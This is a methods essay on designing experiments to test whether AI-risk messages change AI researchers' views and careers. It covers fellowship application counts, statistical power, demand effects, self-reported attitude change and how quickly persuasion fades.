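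Applications for the autumn 2026 group of MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* closed on 23 September, and MIT students had preference. If a researcher in Zurich ignores an invitation to it, we learn nothing about their views on AI risk. The program can also be at the wrong level for the people invited. Its spring 2026 syllabus included a self-paced introduction to neural networks and backpropagation, which might convince a NeurIPS author that the group is for beginners.

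BlueDot's free online course would suit more participants. It takes 30 hours, either in six days or over six weeks. Students read and write for two to three hours before each two-hour video discussion with around eight others, and BlueDot runs groups in many time zones. Experimenters who make a real offer need enough places for everyone who accepts. If 20% of a control group of 290 and 30% of an equally large message group sign up, they need places for 145 people, or about 18 groups of eight.

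Research fellowships require much more of applicants. Besides MATS and SPAR, they include a programme for Anthropic fellows, a pilot that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, Pivotal Research's London programme, and Astra, which Constellation describes in *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*.

| Programme | Length and start | Place | Closing date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 3 months, spring 2026 | Remote, usually 5–20 hours a week | 14 January |
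| Pivotal | 9 weeks from 29 June 2026 | London | 3 May |
| Astra | 5 months from September 2026 | Berkeley | 3 May |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months from 14 September 2026 | Berkeley or remote | 3 May |
| MATS | 12 weeks from 19 January 2027 | Mainly Berkeley and London | 6 September |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months from January 2027 | Berkeley or London for earlier 2026 cohorts | 18 October |

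Three of the six application rounds closed on the same day. A message that reached researchers in mid-April could have led to applications to all three within two weeks, but the same message in mid-May would have led to none. Experimenters should send the message to both groups at the same time of year and keep counting applications until the next round closes.

Pay also varies widely. MATS offers $6,400 a month plus housing and meals, and *Astra Fellowship* gives a stipend of $8,400 a month. Anthropic offered its May and July 2026 cohorts $3,850 a week, or nearly $17,000 a month. The message might persuade a well-paid engineer who can still afford to take only one of these fellowships. In its advice on rejection letters, *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sets aside people who can't get a visa, live in the wrong place or can't spare the time, because these obstacles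 have nothing to do with talent. The obstacles are also unrelated to whether the message persuaded someone.

Competition for fellowship places is severe. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 (5.7%) got offers. Pivotal usually accepts about 3%. SPAR's organisers say one round received 1,500 applications. In autumn 2025, SPAR accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to six to ten.

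Experimenters should count applications rather than acceptances, because acceptance also depends on the selectors and the other applicants. Selectivity also changes from year to year. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. If a message had prompted the same number of applications in both years, counting acceptances would have made it look far less effective in 2025.

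Applications also differ in effort. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) reports that one applicant spent 22 hours on MATS, including 13 on questions for particular mentors, 17.5 on Astra, 9 on SPAR and 3.5 on another fellowship, ERA. MATS estimated that the general form for its following round took one to two hours. Submitting the first form is the cleanest outcome measure, because everyone can do it without being selected. Later stages show more persistence, but only 804 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 reached the stage of applying to particular mentors, mostly because MATS had rejected the others.

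### Actions open to senior researchers

Almost no professor would apply to MATS, even after reading a convincing essay. The winter programme runs from January to April, when most universities are teaching, and it trains people to do research that a professor may already supervise. If 30% of participants are professors, an experiment that counts only fellowship applications will record almost no response from them, however well the message works.

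Mentoring, the alternative suggested earlier for established researchers, takes much less time than a fellowship. SPAR mentors choose to give 2 to 10 hours a week for three months, and SPAR looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student. For MATS's Summer 2025 programme, 115 people applied to be mentors and 57 mentored fellows. As with fellowships, the application is the outcome to count, because MATS accepted only 27% of prospective mentors for the following winter.

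Professors who don't yet know enough about safety to mentor anyone can still do several things that leave a record:

- apply for a grant for safety research. When Arkose spoke to professors, it often discussed funds that were currently open and relevant to their work.
- supervise a student's safety project.
- invite a safety researcher to give a departmental seminar.
- talk to a specialist. Of 14 people who told Arkose what had come of an introduction, nine had spoken to the specialist when Arkose asked six weeks later.

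Before assigning participants to groups, experimenters should ask them about their career stage and location, and whether they could spend three months away. Experimenters can then offer each participant realistic actions, with the same options for comparable people in both groups.

### How many participants each action requires

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect a real effect. Suppose a message doubles the share of researchers who apply for a fellowship, from 2% to 4%. With 100 people in each group, you would expect two applications from the control group and four from the message group. But it would be unsurprising to get three from each, or four from the control group and two from the message group.

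The standard error measures how much the difference between the groups typically varies through luck. If the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and each group has $n$ people, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For 2%, 4% and 100 people, this is 2.4 percentage points, which is more than the two-point effect itself.

By convention, experimenters treat a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. This is called a two-sided 5% test because, when the message has no effect, a difference that large occurs by chance 5% of the time. In the example, the difference would have to exceed 4.7 points, and the experiment would have only about a one-in-eight chance of detecting the effect.

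To raise that chance to 80%, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Setting $p_2 - p_1 = 2.80 \times SE$ and solving for $n$ gives the number of people needed in each group:

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

For a rating, the formula applied earlier to Field's experiment rearranges to $n \approx 15.7/d^2$, where $d$ is the effect in SDs. Because $d$ is squared, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

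The next table adds the number of researchers that experimenters would have to invite. It uses the response rates of two surveys that offered AI researchers $50: 15% for the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues and 6.2% for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*.

| Change to detect | People per group | Invitations at a 15% response | Invitations at a 6.2% response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 | 51,000 | 123,000 |
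| 2% to 4% | 1,140 | 15,200 | 36,800 |
| 20% to 30% | 290 | 3,900 | 9,400 |
| 0.2 SD in a rating | 390 | 5,200 | 12,600 |

Grace and colleagues wrote to every author they could find from six leading AI publication venues and had 18,459 working addresses. With that many addresses, an experiment couldn't detect a rise from 2% to 3% at either response rate. It could detect a rise from 2% to 4% only at the higher rate, and would have to use most of the addresses. At $50 each, the 2,280 participants needed to detect the rise to 4% would cost $114,000.

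Experimenters can't count on the higher rate, either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 20% response rate in 2019, when 524 of 2,652 conference authors replied. According to AI Impacts, a more recent survey similar in size to the one by Grace and colleagues got 4%. The methods differed, so this isn't clear evidence that response rates are declining, but 15% looks better than typical.

A baseline of 2% may also be too high for a single fellowship. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, 28% of the 1,296 applicants in the cohort before summer 2026, or about 360 people, were educated to doctoral level. If all of them had been among those 18,459 authors, about 2% of the authors would have applied. Many probably weren't, though the 360 may leave out some published PhD students who were listed under a lower degree.

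Screening for eligibility saves money. Suppose 40% of researchers are eligible for a fellowship, and the message raises applications among them from 5% to 10%. Across the whole sample, applications rise from 2% to 4%, and experimenters need 1,140 people per group to detect the difference. If they pay only eligible people to read the message, they need about 430 per group. They would still have to screen about 1,080 people to fill each group, so screening does little to solve the shortage of addresses.

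They could also skip the paid survey, email the message to a random half of the 18,459 addresses, and then look for both halves in programme records. With about 9,200 people in each group, they could detect a rise from 2% to 2.6%. But most people won't read an unsolicited essay. If one in five does, a two-point effect on readers becomes a 0.4-point effect on the whole group, and detecting a rise from 2% to 2.4% takes about 21,000 people per group. An email experiment is better for testing the email itself. For example, about 2,450 addresses per group would be enough to distinguish an invitation with a 2.9% response rate from one with 1.7%, the two rates Arkose saw.

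For a paid experiment of realistic size, the best choice is therefore an action that requires some effort but that perhaps one in five participants would take without seeing the message, such as attending one online discussion. Nobody has published that rate for AI researchers, so experimenters should run a pilot to find it. They can still record fellowship applications, but they shouldn't treat finding no difference between groups as evidence that the message failed.

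### Misleading counts

Some participants will click on any link after ten minutes of reading. Experimenters can find out how many by offering a link on an unrelated subject, such as cheaper ways to train models, next to the one on safety. If the message raises clicks on both links by the same amount, it has probably made people restless or curious in general.

Participants who are earning $50 may also assume that accepting an offer is part of the job. The same concern applies to the petition experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, which also paid participants. Experimenters can pay people first, tell them that the study session is over, and send the invitation a few days later. Fewer people will accept, but those who do will be responding to an email during a normal working week, which is much closer to how field-builders would reach them.

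Researchers talk to their colleagues, especially about an unusual essay they were paid to read. If a fifth of the control group hears the argument this way and responds as strongly as the message group, a true rise from 2% to 4% will be measured as a rise from 2.4% to 4%. Detecting the smaller rise takes about 1,900 people per group instead of 1,140. Researchers may also have a financial reason to tell colleagues about Pivotal's fellowship, because Pivotal pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a successful applicant.

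The usual remedy is to randomise whole labs, so that people who share an office get the same text. But members of a lab resemble one another, so each extra member adds less information than a stranger would. The required sample grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of participants per lab and $\rho$ is the similarity of their outcomes, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). With five participants per lab and a similarity of 0.05, the factor is 1.2, and 1,140 people become about 1,370. In this example that is a better bargain than letting the groups mix. It also lets experimenters count a lab-mate who joins a reading group because a colleague wouldn't stop talking about the essay, which field-builders would certainly want to include.

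Publicity that reaches everyone is less of a problem. MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme on a mailing list for language researchers, so members of a control group could easily have heard of it. This wouldn't bias the comparison, since the message group would have seen the same advert, but the experiment would then measure the argument's effect on people who already know about the fellowship.

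Unequal tracking can make a message seem effective when it isn't. Suppose 4% of both groups apply for a fellowship, but experimenters find 90% of the applications from the message group and only 60% from the control group. They will record application rates of 3.6% and 2.4%, and the message will seem to have raised applications by half. This could easily happen if the experimenters have sent more emails to the message group, or if only its members have a unique link. Follow-up surveys are especially vulnerable because so many people ignore them. MATS got answers from only 46% of even its own alumni in 2024. Experimenters should search the same records, on the same dates, for everyone they originally assigned to a group, including those who didn't finish reading the message.

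### Consent and privacy

Anonymous surveys are easy to run but make it hard to track participants over time. At the Harvard event, about 180 people attended, 129 answered the first poll and 113 the second, but Kestin and Soares could match only 89 people across the two polls. They did not treat the study as human subjects research because it was voluntary and anonymous. Experimenters who look for participants' names among fellowship applicants a year later can't rely on that reasoning and should get approval from an ethics board.

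Experimenters should also ask for consent before assigning people to groups. If they ask after showing the message, people who liked it may be more likely to agree, so the researchers they can follow in the message group will be unusually sympathetic. The consent form should state what kinds of records they will check, for how long, and how to withdraw. It doesn't have to mention that the study is about AI safety. "We may look at your later publications, jobs and applications to research programmes" is accurate and reveals little about the study's purpose.

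Matching participants to fellowship applicants needs care because the information can hurt people. A researcher at a frontier lab may not want a manager to know that they applied to leave, and an applicant may not want the fellowship's selectors to know that they took part in an experiment on persuasion. One solution is for the experimenters and the programme to send their lists to an independent data manager, who returns only a study number and a yes or no for each participant. Scrambling the email addresses with a standard formula isn't enough, because anyone could run the same formula on the published addresses of conference authors and look for matches.

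The matching will miss some people because many researchers have both a university email address and a private one, so experimenters should ask for both. Even a single programme's records can contain duplicates. In its analysis of five cohorts, MATS (2026) replaced personal details with identity numbers and still had to remove between 3 and 24 duplicates per cohort.

Removing names from the published results may not keep participants anonymous either. If a paper mentions a full professor of robotics who moved into safety after reading the essay, many people in the field will know who it is. Arkose did not publicise individual successes because of data privacy, although it was short of money and the publicity would presumably have helped it raise funds. Experimenters can report totals for broad groups, such as students and faculty, and ask permission before describing any one person's career.

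## Estimate how much of an immediate answer is politeness or guesswork

An opinion given a few minutes after a message may be partly politeness. Suppose a researcher reads an essay on why AI could end humanity, and the next screen asks how likely that is. The researcher can easily guess which answer the experimenters hope for, and may type 10% instead of 5% to be helpful. In the data, this demand effect looks the same as persuasion.

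Experiments with paid online participants suggest that demand effects are usually small. But the effects of AI risk messages are often small too, and no published study seems to have measured demand effects among AI researchers.

### How a demand effect arises

Participants can only help the experimenters if they guess what result the experimenters want and know which answer would support it. In many experiments, this is difficult. For example, Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, asked Americans whether their country should attack a state that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the state was a democracy and others that it wasn't. Each participant saw only one version, so to help they would have had to work out that another version existed and how the experimenters expected the answers to differ. Helping is easier after an essay on AI risk, because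 participants only have to say that they are worried.

Other influences on an immediate answer are easy to confuse with demand:

- Social desirability is the wish to give a respectable answer, whatever the experimenters want. A researcher whose colleagues think talk of extinction is unscientific may give a low estimate even though the experimenters hope for a high one.
- The wish to appear consistent can hide a real change. Someone who typed 5% before reading the essay may type 5% again to avoid looking easily swayed.
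- Salience is the extra weight people give to whatever they have just been thinking about. After ten minutes on AI catastrophe, a reader may honestly feel more worried than they will at lunch.

Random assignment doesn't remove demand effects, because the message itself can cause them. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, split a measured effect into three parts:

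$$\text{measured effect} = \text{true effect} + D_{\text{message}} - D_{\text{control}}$$

Here $D$ is the amount by which demand raises the average answer in each group. The two amounts cancel if they are equal, but in an experiment on AI risk they probably won't be. A control group that has read about satellites has little reason to think the experimenters want a high estimate of extinction risk, so $D_{\text{control}}$ is close to zero and nearly all of $D_{\text{message}}$ remains in the result.

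De Quidt and colleagues give an example in which people share $10 with a stranger and would naturally give $4 in either of two versions of the game. If one version makes them think the experimenters want generosity, they may give $5. If the other seems to invite selfishness, they may give nothing. The measured difference would then be $5, even though the true effect is zero.

### Evidence from online participants

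Mummolo and Peterson looked for demand effects by telling some participants the hypothesis. They repeated five well-known political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people, some from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (an online marketplace for small paid tasks) and some from a survey company. Without being told, a third of participants picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. In the first survey, stating it raised that share by 14 percentage points in one experiment and 19 in the other. If participants generally tried to help the researchers, the treatment effects should have been larger among those who had been told, but they weren't.

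Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, the treatment effect grew by 14 points in the nuclear weapons experiment and by about five in an experiment on welfare. The survey company's participants showed no clear change. Some people can apparently produce the expected result when they are paid to, but there was no sign that they did so without the bonus.

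Mummolo and Peterson also made a pessimistic estimate of the effect of demand. People who had guessed the hypothesis of one experiment showed a treatment effect six points larger in the next than people who had not, though chance could explain the gap. If demand caused the whole gap, it would inflate a typical effect from about 18 points to 21. When they subtracted three points from 40 published results, only two lost statistical significance, so they concluded that demand matters mainly in studies of very small effects.

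Most political scientists could ignore a bias of three percentage points, but it may well matter in studies of AI risk messages. In Grace and Young's poll of the US public, the average estimate of the risk rose by about 1.3 points after people read an argument, so a three-point bias would be more than twice as large as that change.

De Quidt and colleagues measured how much people changed their behavior when experimenters openly asked them to. About 16,000 people on Mechanical Turk and 3,000 from a panel representative of the US population each did one of 11 tasks, such as sharing money, investing it or pressing keys for pay. In the weak request, the experimenters said they expected participants to give, invest or work more (or less) than they normally would. In the strong request, they said participants would "do us a favor" by doing so.

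| Request | Average gap between people asked for more and people asked for less | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.13 SD | Near 0 to 0.29 SD |
| Strong | 0.6 SD | 0.23 to 1.06 SD |

De Quidt and colleagues think even the weak request gives people a clearer signal than a typical experiment does, and conclude that typical demand effects are probably modest. AI researchers' answers to the extinction question have an SD of 23 points, so 0.13 SD is again about three points.

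Later experiments mostly agree. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) is the most relevant, because one of its experiments tested an attempt to change people's attitudes to a group. The three experiments covered 2,254 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for research. Learning the hypothesis changed what participants thought the study was about but had no detectable effect on their answers.

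Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether a dishonest experimenter could create a false result by making strong requests in opposite directions to two groups. They used students as well as people from Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Real effects persisted despite the requests. For example, students asked to bid lower still offered an average of $1.74 for a one-in-ten chance of winning $10, which has an expected value of $1. But where the true effect was zero, the opposing requests created a false one in the larger online samples. This is a concern for field-builders because an essay that changes nobody's mind could appear modestly successful.

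*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies in which experimenters had openly signalled what they expected. On average, the signals moved answers 0.21 SD towards the hypothesis, as large an effect as a field-builder might hope to get from an essay. The effects varied so much that a new study of this kind could plausibly find anything from a shift of 0.89 SD towards the hypothesis to one of 0.46 SD away from it. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of them go against the hypothesis.

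de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the evidence from economics and find that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. Their conclusion is compatible with the meta-analysis, since a bias can be small in most experiments and large in a few. An experiment in which participants read an argument and then rate its conclusion makes its purpose unusually obvious, so experimenters shouldn't assume that theirs is one of the safe ones.

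### Why researchers may respond differently

Inattention protects many online surveys from demand effects. Many of Mummolo and Peterson's participants couldn't identify the hypothesis minutes after reading it, and people can't support a hypothesis they haven't noticed. In the representative panel that de Quidt and colleagues used, about 65% failed an attention check, and those who passed responded more strongly to requests. AI researchers reading about their own field for $50 will probably pay attention, and many of them design experiments for a living, so they may also guess the hypothesis.

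Personal contact may affect answers more than anything in the text. Mummolo and Peterson point out that most demand effects in laboratory studies come from subtle cues that experimenters give in person. They mention an online study in which changing the researcher's apparent race and gender made no clear difference. By contrast, de Quidt and colleagues cite experiments in Sierra Leone in which the presence of a white foreigner changed how much money people gave away. Much outreach to AI researchers happens in person or on a call, as Gates's interviews did, and participants may expect to meet the same people again at conferences.

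Sceptical researchers may also lower their estimates out of irritation if they learn that a field-building group paid for the study and see it as propaganda. Psychologists call such people negativistic participants. They were rare in an experiment by de Quidt and colleagues, in which people did a task twice, the second time with a strong request. About 65% did as asked, 30% didn't change their choice, and 5% did the opposite. But those participants had no reason to dislike the request, while researchers who consider AI risk to be hype might.

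If 20% of a message group raise their answers by five points to be helpful and another 20% lower theirs by five points in protest, the average bias is zero even though 40% of the answers are false. If the protesters outnumber the helpers, a real effect will look smaller than it is. This could have happened in Field's experiment, where AI experts' answers moved only slightly towards concern, but nobody asked them what they thought the study was for.

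To test whether the sponsor matters, experimenters could randomly tell half of each group only which university is running the study, and tell the other half who funded it as well. If the message works much better on participants who don't know who the funder is, some of those who do know are probably resisting the message. At the end, experimenters should tell everyone who funded the study. The invitation should be neutral in any case, like the emails for the 2024 survey on AI and subjective experience.

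### Asking people whether they changed their minds

The most impressive figures in AI risk outreach come from asking people how much a message affected them. In Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, 100 people in the United States each read one of four short texts about AI risk. Twenty were Wilson's friends and family, and the other 80 came from Prolific. They spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey, and 79% said the reading had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. Wilson concludes that influencing how people see these risks is highly tractable.

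The question was "Has this reading impacted your concern about catastrophic risks from AI", which makes the desired answer almost obvious. Participants could choose "no change", one of three degrees of "more concerned", or a single "less concerned" option. There was no control text, so we don't know how many people would have ticked "slightly more concerned" after reading about some other subject for three minutes. Wilson also reports an effect size (Cohen's *f*) of 0.228 and calls it a moderate impact on concern, but it measures how much responses differed between the four texts, not how much reading any of them changed people's concern. The differences between texts were small enough to be due to chance.

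Even a sincere participant may misreport a change. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) starts with a 2017 poll about Roy Moore, a US Senate candidate accused of sexual misconduct against underage women. Asked how the allegations affected their support, 29% of Alabama voters said they were more likely to vote for Moore. Most of them were probably saying that they supported Moore anyway, not that the allegations had won them over. Graham and Coppock use the term "response substitution" for using a question about change to express an existing opinion. Similarly, someone who has worried about AI for years may tick "much more concerned" because it is the closest option to "very concerned".

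Graham and Coppock compared people's reports of how information had changed their opinions with the results of randomised experiments on the same information. According to the *Errata* to their article, self-reported change had the opposite direction to the experimental estimate in 12 of 20 comparisons. They suggest asking people for their current opinion, followed by what it would have been without the information. With that format, the direction was wrong in only three of the 20. SurveyMonkey, a survey software company, tried both formats on concern about COVID after a new variant appeared. When asked directly about change, 39% said they had become more concerned, compared with 17% in the two-step version.

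The two-step format still relies on people's guesses about themselves. An experiment with a control group doesn't need it, because experimenters can ask everyone how concerned they are now and compare the groups. Grace and Young polled people before and after reading, and only 20% of the main sample raised their estimate of the risk, a much lower figure than Wilson's 79%. The texts and outcomes differed, so the wording of the question can't explain the entire gap, but I suspect it explains a lot of it.

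Arkose's results come from machine learning professionals, the population field-builders care about, and have similar problems. Of those who gave feedback, 78% said their call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, but they had just received the call for free and were answering the organisation that gave it. Only 52% gave feedback, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40%, if none of the others felt the same, to nearly 90%, if all of them did. This range doesn't account for the possibility that some people said yes out of politeness.

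An earlier breakdown is more informative than the headline. In Arkose's *Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved*, 86 people had answered after 161 calls, and 79% reported some acceleration:

| Expected effect of the call | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|
| Acceleration of up to 3 months | 61.6% |
| Acceleration of 3 to 12 months | 13.9% |
| Significant change of trajectory | 3.5% |

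More than three-quarters of the positive answers were in the mildest category, which is also the obvious choice for someone being polite. Only three people (3.5%) expected a significant change of trajectory. All the answers were also predictions, because the question asked how the call would change people's future involvement. The headline figure of 79% therefore depends mostly on answers that are easy to give and hard to check. For an organisation that wants to redirect careers, 3.5% is a better starting point.

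### The Harvard event

Kestin and Soares avoided some of these problems by asking the same question before and after their event at Harvard. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers they could match, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The difference comes from the way people answered. Instead of typing a number, they chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares replaced each range with its midpoint:

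| Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | 30% |
| 40–60% | 50% |
| 60–80% | 70% |
| 80–95% | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | 97.5% |

With 89 people, the median is the 45th-lowest answer. That answer has to be one of the seven midpoints, so the median stays at 50% until the 45th answer is in the next range, then jumps to 70%. In the most extreme case, 44 people are already at 60% or above, and one more moves from 59% to 61%. The median then rises by 20 points, but the mean rises by only 20/89, or about 0.2 points.

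Of the participants, 29 moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. The mean is the better summary here, but it is also approximate, because a small move across a boundary counts as 20 points and a larger move within a range counts as zero.

Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times as likely under their best-fitting explanation as they would be if people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates. That makes chance a very poor explanation, but it doesn't distinguish persuasion from politeness, since both would raise the reported estimates. They acknowledge that the audience may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates, and that anonymous polling reduces this pressure but doesn't eliminate it.

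They also take the accompanying rise in confidence as evidence that people really updated their beliefs. This evidence is weak, because someone trying to please might choose a higher number on both questions.

The pattern by familiarity is more useful. Of those who had heard a little about the subject, 60% moved up, compared with 39% of those with moderate exposure, 22% of those with a great deal and none of the ten self-described experts. We would expect this gradient if people were learning something new, but not if a politeness bias affected everyone equally. But newcomers hold their estimates least firmly, so they may be the easiest to nudge as well as to persuade.

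### Controls, follow-ups and costly choices

People who read a control text on an unrelated subject can't guess from it which answer about AI risk the experimenters want. Experimenters can therefore add a third group that reads a page stating that AI could cause human extinction, without the reasons for thinking so. Like readers of the full essay, this group will have the subject in mind and know which answer the experimenters probably hope for. If the essay raises concern more than the page does, its argument is probably responsible. This comparison may underestimate the essay's total effect, since the bare claim could also persuade some people.

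A follow-up survey is most convincing if participants don't recognize it as a follow-up. A few days after the message, a different member of the team could send them a survey on ten issues in machine learning, including catastrophic risk. Few would connect the question with the message, and they would feel less pressure to please anyone or to repeat their earlier answer. The experimenters shouldn't claim that the two surveys are unrelated. The original consent form can say that participants may receive other surveys from the same university, and a final message can explain the connection. Real persuasion also fades in those few days, so a smaller effect in the second survey doesn't prove that the first answers were merely polite.

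At the end of the study, experimenters should ask participants what they think its purpose was, who they think paid for it and which result they think the experimenters wanted. Asking earlier could create the suspicion these questions are meant to measure. Dropping everyone who guessed correctly would bias the comparison, because the remaining groups would no longer be alike. Nearly everyone who reads an essay on extinction will guess the purpose, while few people in the control group will. Mummolo and Peterson avoided this problem by sorting people according to whether they had guessed the purpose of an earlier, separate experiment. A survey of AI researchers could do the same by starting with a short experiment on, say, peer review.

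Real choices reduce politeness only if participants have to give up enough money or time. With stakes of about $1, de Quidt and colleagues found that people choosing for real money went along with requests about as much as people making hypothetical choices. But in a task where people pressed keys for ten minutes, a strong request changed their effort about 3.5 times as much when they were unpaid as when they earned a cent per 100 points. De Quidt and colleagues estimated that participants valued pleasing the experimenter about as much as a 20% rise in that tiny rate of pay. Few researchers would spend an evening in a reading group just to please an experimenter, but they might well click a link or give away part of a small bonus.

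### Putting bounds on the effect

If doubts remain, experimenters can measure how much participants would change their answers to please them. In the method that de Quidt and colleagues developed, some people in each group are asked to go higher and others to go lower. For AI risk, the weak request might be "We expect that people who take this survey will give higher estimates than they normally would", with "lower" in the other version. The following averages are invented, and show the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe in per cent:

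| Group | Request to go lower | No request | Request to go higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 13.2 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| Control | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.8 |

The ordinary treatment effect is 14.0 − 10.0 = 4.0 points. For the lowest plausible effect, compare message readers who were asked to go lower with control readers who were asked to go higher. For the highest, do the reverse:

$$\text{lower bound} = 13.2 - 10.8 = 2.4, \qquad \text{upper bound} = 15.0 - 9.5 = 5.5$$

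A demand effect of this strength could account for at most 1.6 of the four points, so the message probably changed some minds. If the lower bound had been −1, politeness alone could explain the result.

Comparing groups that got the same request can also give a single corrected estimate, because the groups then have more similar ideas about what the experimenters want. The effect is 4.2 points (15.0 − 10.8) if everyone is asked to go higher and 3.7 points (13.2 − 9.5) if everyone is asked to go lower. Both are close to the original 4.0, which is reassuring.

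The method works only if the request gives participants a stronger hint about what the experimenters expect than the rest of the study does. De Quidt and colleagues believe their weak request usually meets this condition. But an essay that spends ten minutes arguing for a conclusion may be a stronger hint than the weak request's single sentence, so it would be prudent to try the strong request as well.

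Strong requests give much wider bounds than weak ones. When de Quidt and colleagues tested how far pay increased effort, the bounds were 0.67 to 0.75 SD with weak requests and 0.23 to 1.21 SD with strong ones. Their effect was large enough that both ranges stayed above zero. For an effect of 0.2 SD, the bounds from strong requests would almost certainly include zero.

The bounds can also be misleadingly narrow when some participants do the opposite of what they are asked. If as many researchers defy a request as obey it, the average won't move, even though many answers are insincere. Experimenters can ask the question normally, then repeat it at the end of the survey with a request. Anyone whose answer moves away from the request is probably a defier, and experimenters can reverse that person's request when they calculate the bounds. In two of the tasks that de Quidt and colleagues studied,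 this approach gave results similar to those from separate groups.

Repeating the question also makes bounding possible with far fewer people. With separate groups and an SD of 23 points, detecting a lower bound of 2.4 takes about 1,440 people in each of the four groups that get a request, or nearly 5,800 researchers in total. That is more than twice as many as answered the 2023 survey. If the same people answer twice, precision depends on how much the changes in their answers vary. If those changes have an SD of five points, 100 people per request in each group would give the average shift a standard error of half a point.

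Measuring the four-point effect itself takes about 520 people per group if experimenters ask only after the message, but about 190 if they also have earlier answers that correlate at 0.8 with the later ones. Asking immediately before the essay would encourage people to keep their answers consistent, so experimenters should include the earlier question in a survey on several subjects a week or two beforehand.

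## Measure how quickly the effect fades

Much of an essay's effect on a researcher's opinions may fade before the next fellowship round closes. Experiments with the general public have found anything from a complete loss within a week to almost no loss in two months, so experimenters need to measure the rate of decay in their own study rather than take it from another.

### Share retained and half-life

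The share retained is the treatment effect at a later date divided by the effect straight after the message:

$$R(t) = \frac{E(t)}{E(0)}$$

Here $E(t)$ is the treatment effect $t$ days after the message. The half-life, $h$, is the time the effect takes to halve. If the effect goes on halving at the same rate, it follows an exponential curve:

$$E(t) = E(0) \cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

Suppose a message raises concern by 0.30 SD on day 0, and the effect falls to 0.15 SD by day 14. If the effect decays exponentially, its half-life is 14 days. Day 90 is 6.4 half-lives after the message, so the predicted effect is about 0.003 SD.

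But part of an effect may last. A reader might soon lose the uneasy mood that an essay created and still remember its argument about shutdown a year later. A second model lets the effect fall towards a floor, $F$:

$$E(t) = F + (E(0) - F) \cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

If experimenters measure 0.13 SD on day 90, that is nearly 40 times what the first model predicts. The second model fits if the floor is about 0.13 SD and the other 0.17 SD halves every four and a half days:

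| Day | Exponential | Exponential with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 SD | 0.30 SD |
| 14 | 0.15 SD | 0.15 SD |
| 30 | 0.07 SD | 0.13 SD |
| 90 | 0.003 SD | 0.13 SD |

The models predict the same effect on days 0 and 14, so experimenters who measured only on those days couldn't choose between them. The floor model has three unknowns (the initial effect, the floor and the half-life), so estimating it takes at least three waves of questions. A fourth wave would show whether the curve fits.

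Detecting a small late effect also takes a large sample. A study without baseline answers needs about 175 people per group to detect an effect of 0.30 SD on day 0, but about 930 per group to detect 0.13 SD on day 90. If baseline answers correlate at 0.7 with the day-90 answers, adjusting for them reduces the day-90 requirement to about 470 per group.

A half-life is hard to interpret without knowing which curve produced it. In *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) fitted several curves to the effects of television advertising in the 2000 US presidential election. The half-life was 11 days with an exponential curve but two days with a power curve, which drops steeply and then flattens. The power curve fitted slightly better. Experimenters should therefore report the effect at every wave and treat the half-life as a rough summary.

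### What lasted in other experiments

In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomised when and how heavily the Texas governor's campaign advertised in different areas. According to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, the television ads improved the governor's standing by 4.73 percentage points in the week they ran, but the effect a week later was −0.17 points.

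Newspaper opinion pieces are more like the essays that field-builders send, and they did much better. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, gave workers on Mechanical Turk one of five libertarian articles, on subjects such as the flat tax, or nothing. Reading took two to four minutes and moved views on the article's subject by 0.28 to 0.70 SD. About half of the effect remained after both 10 and 30 days. If it had kept halving every 10 days, only an eighth would have remained after 30, so the results fit a decline that levels off much better than plain exponential decay.

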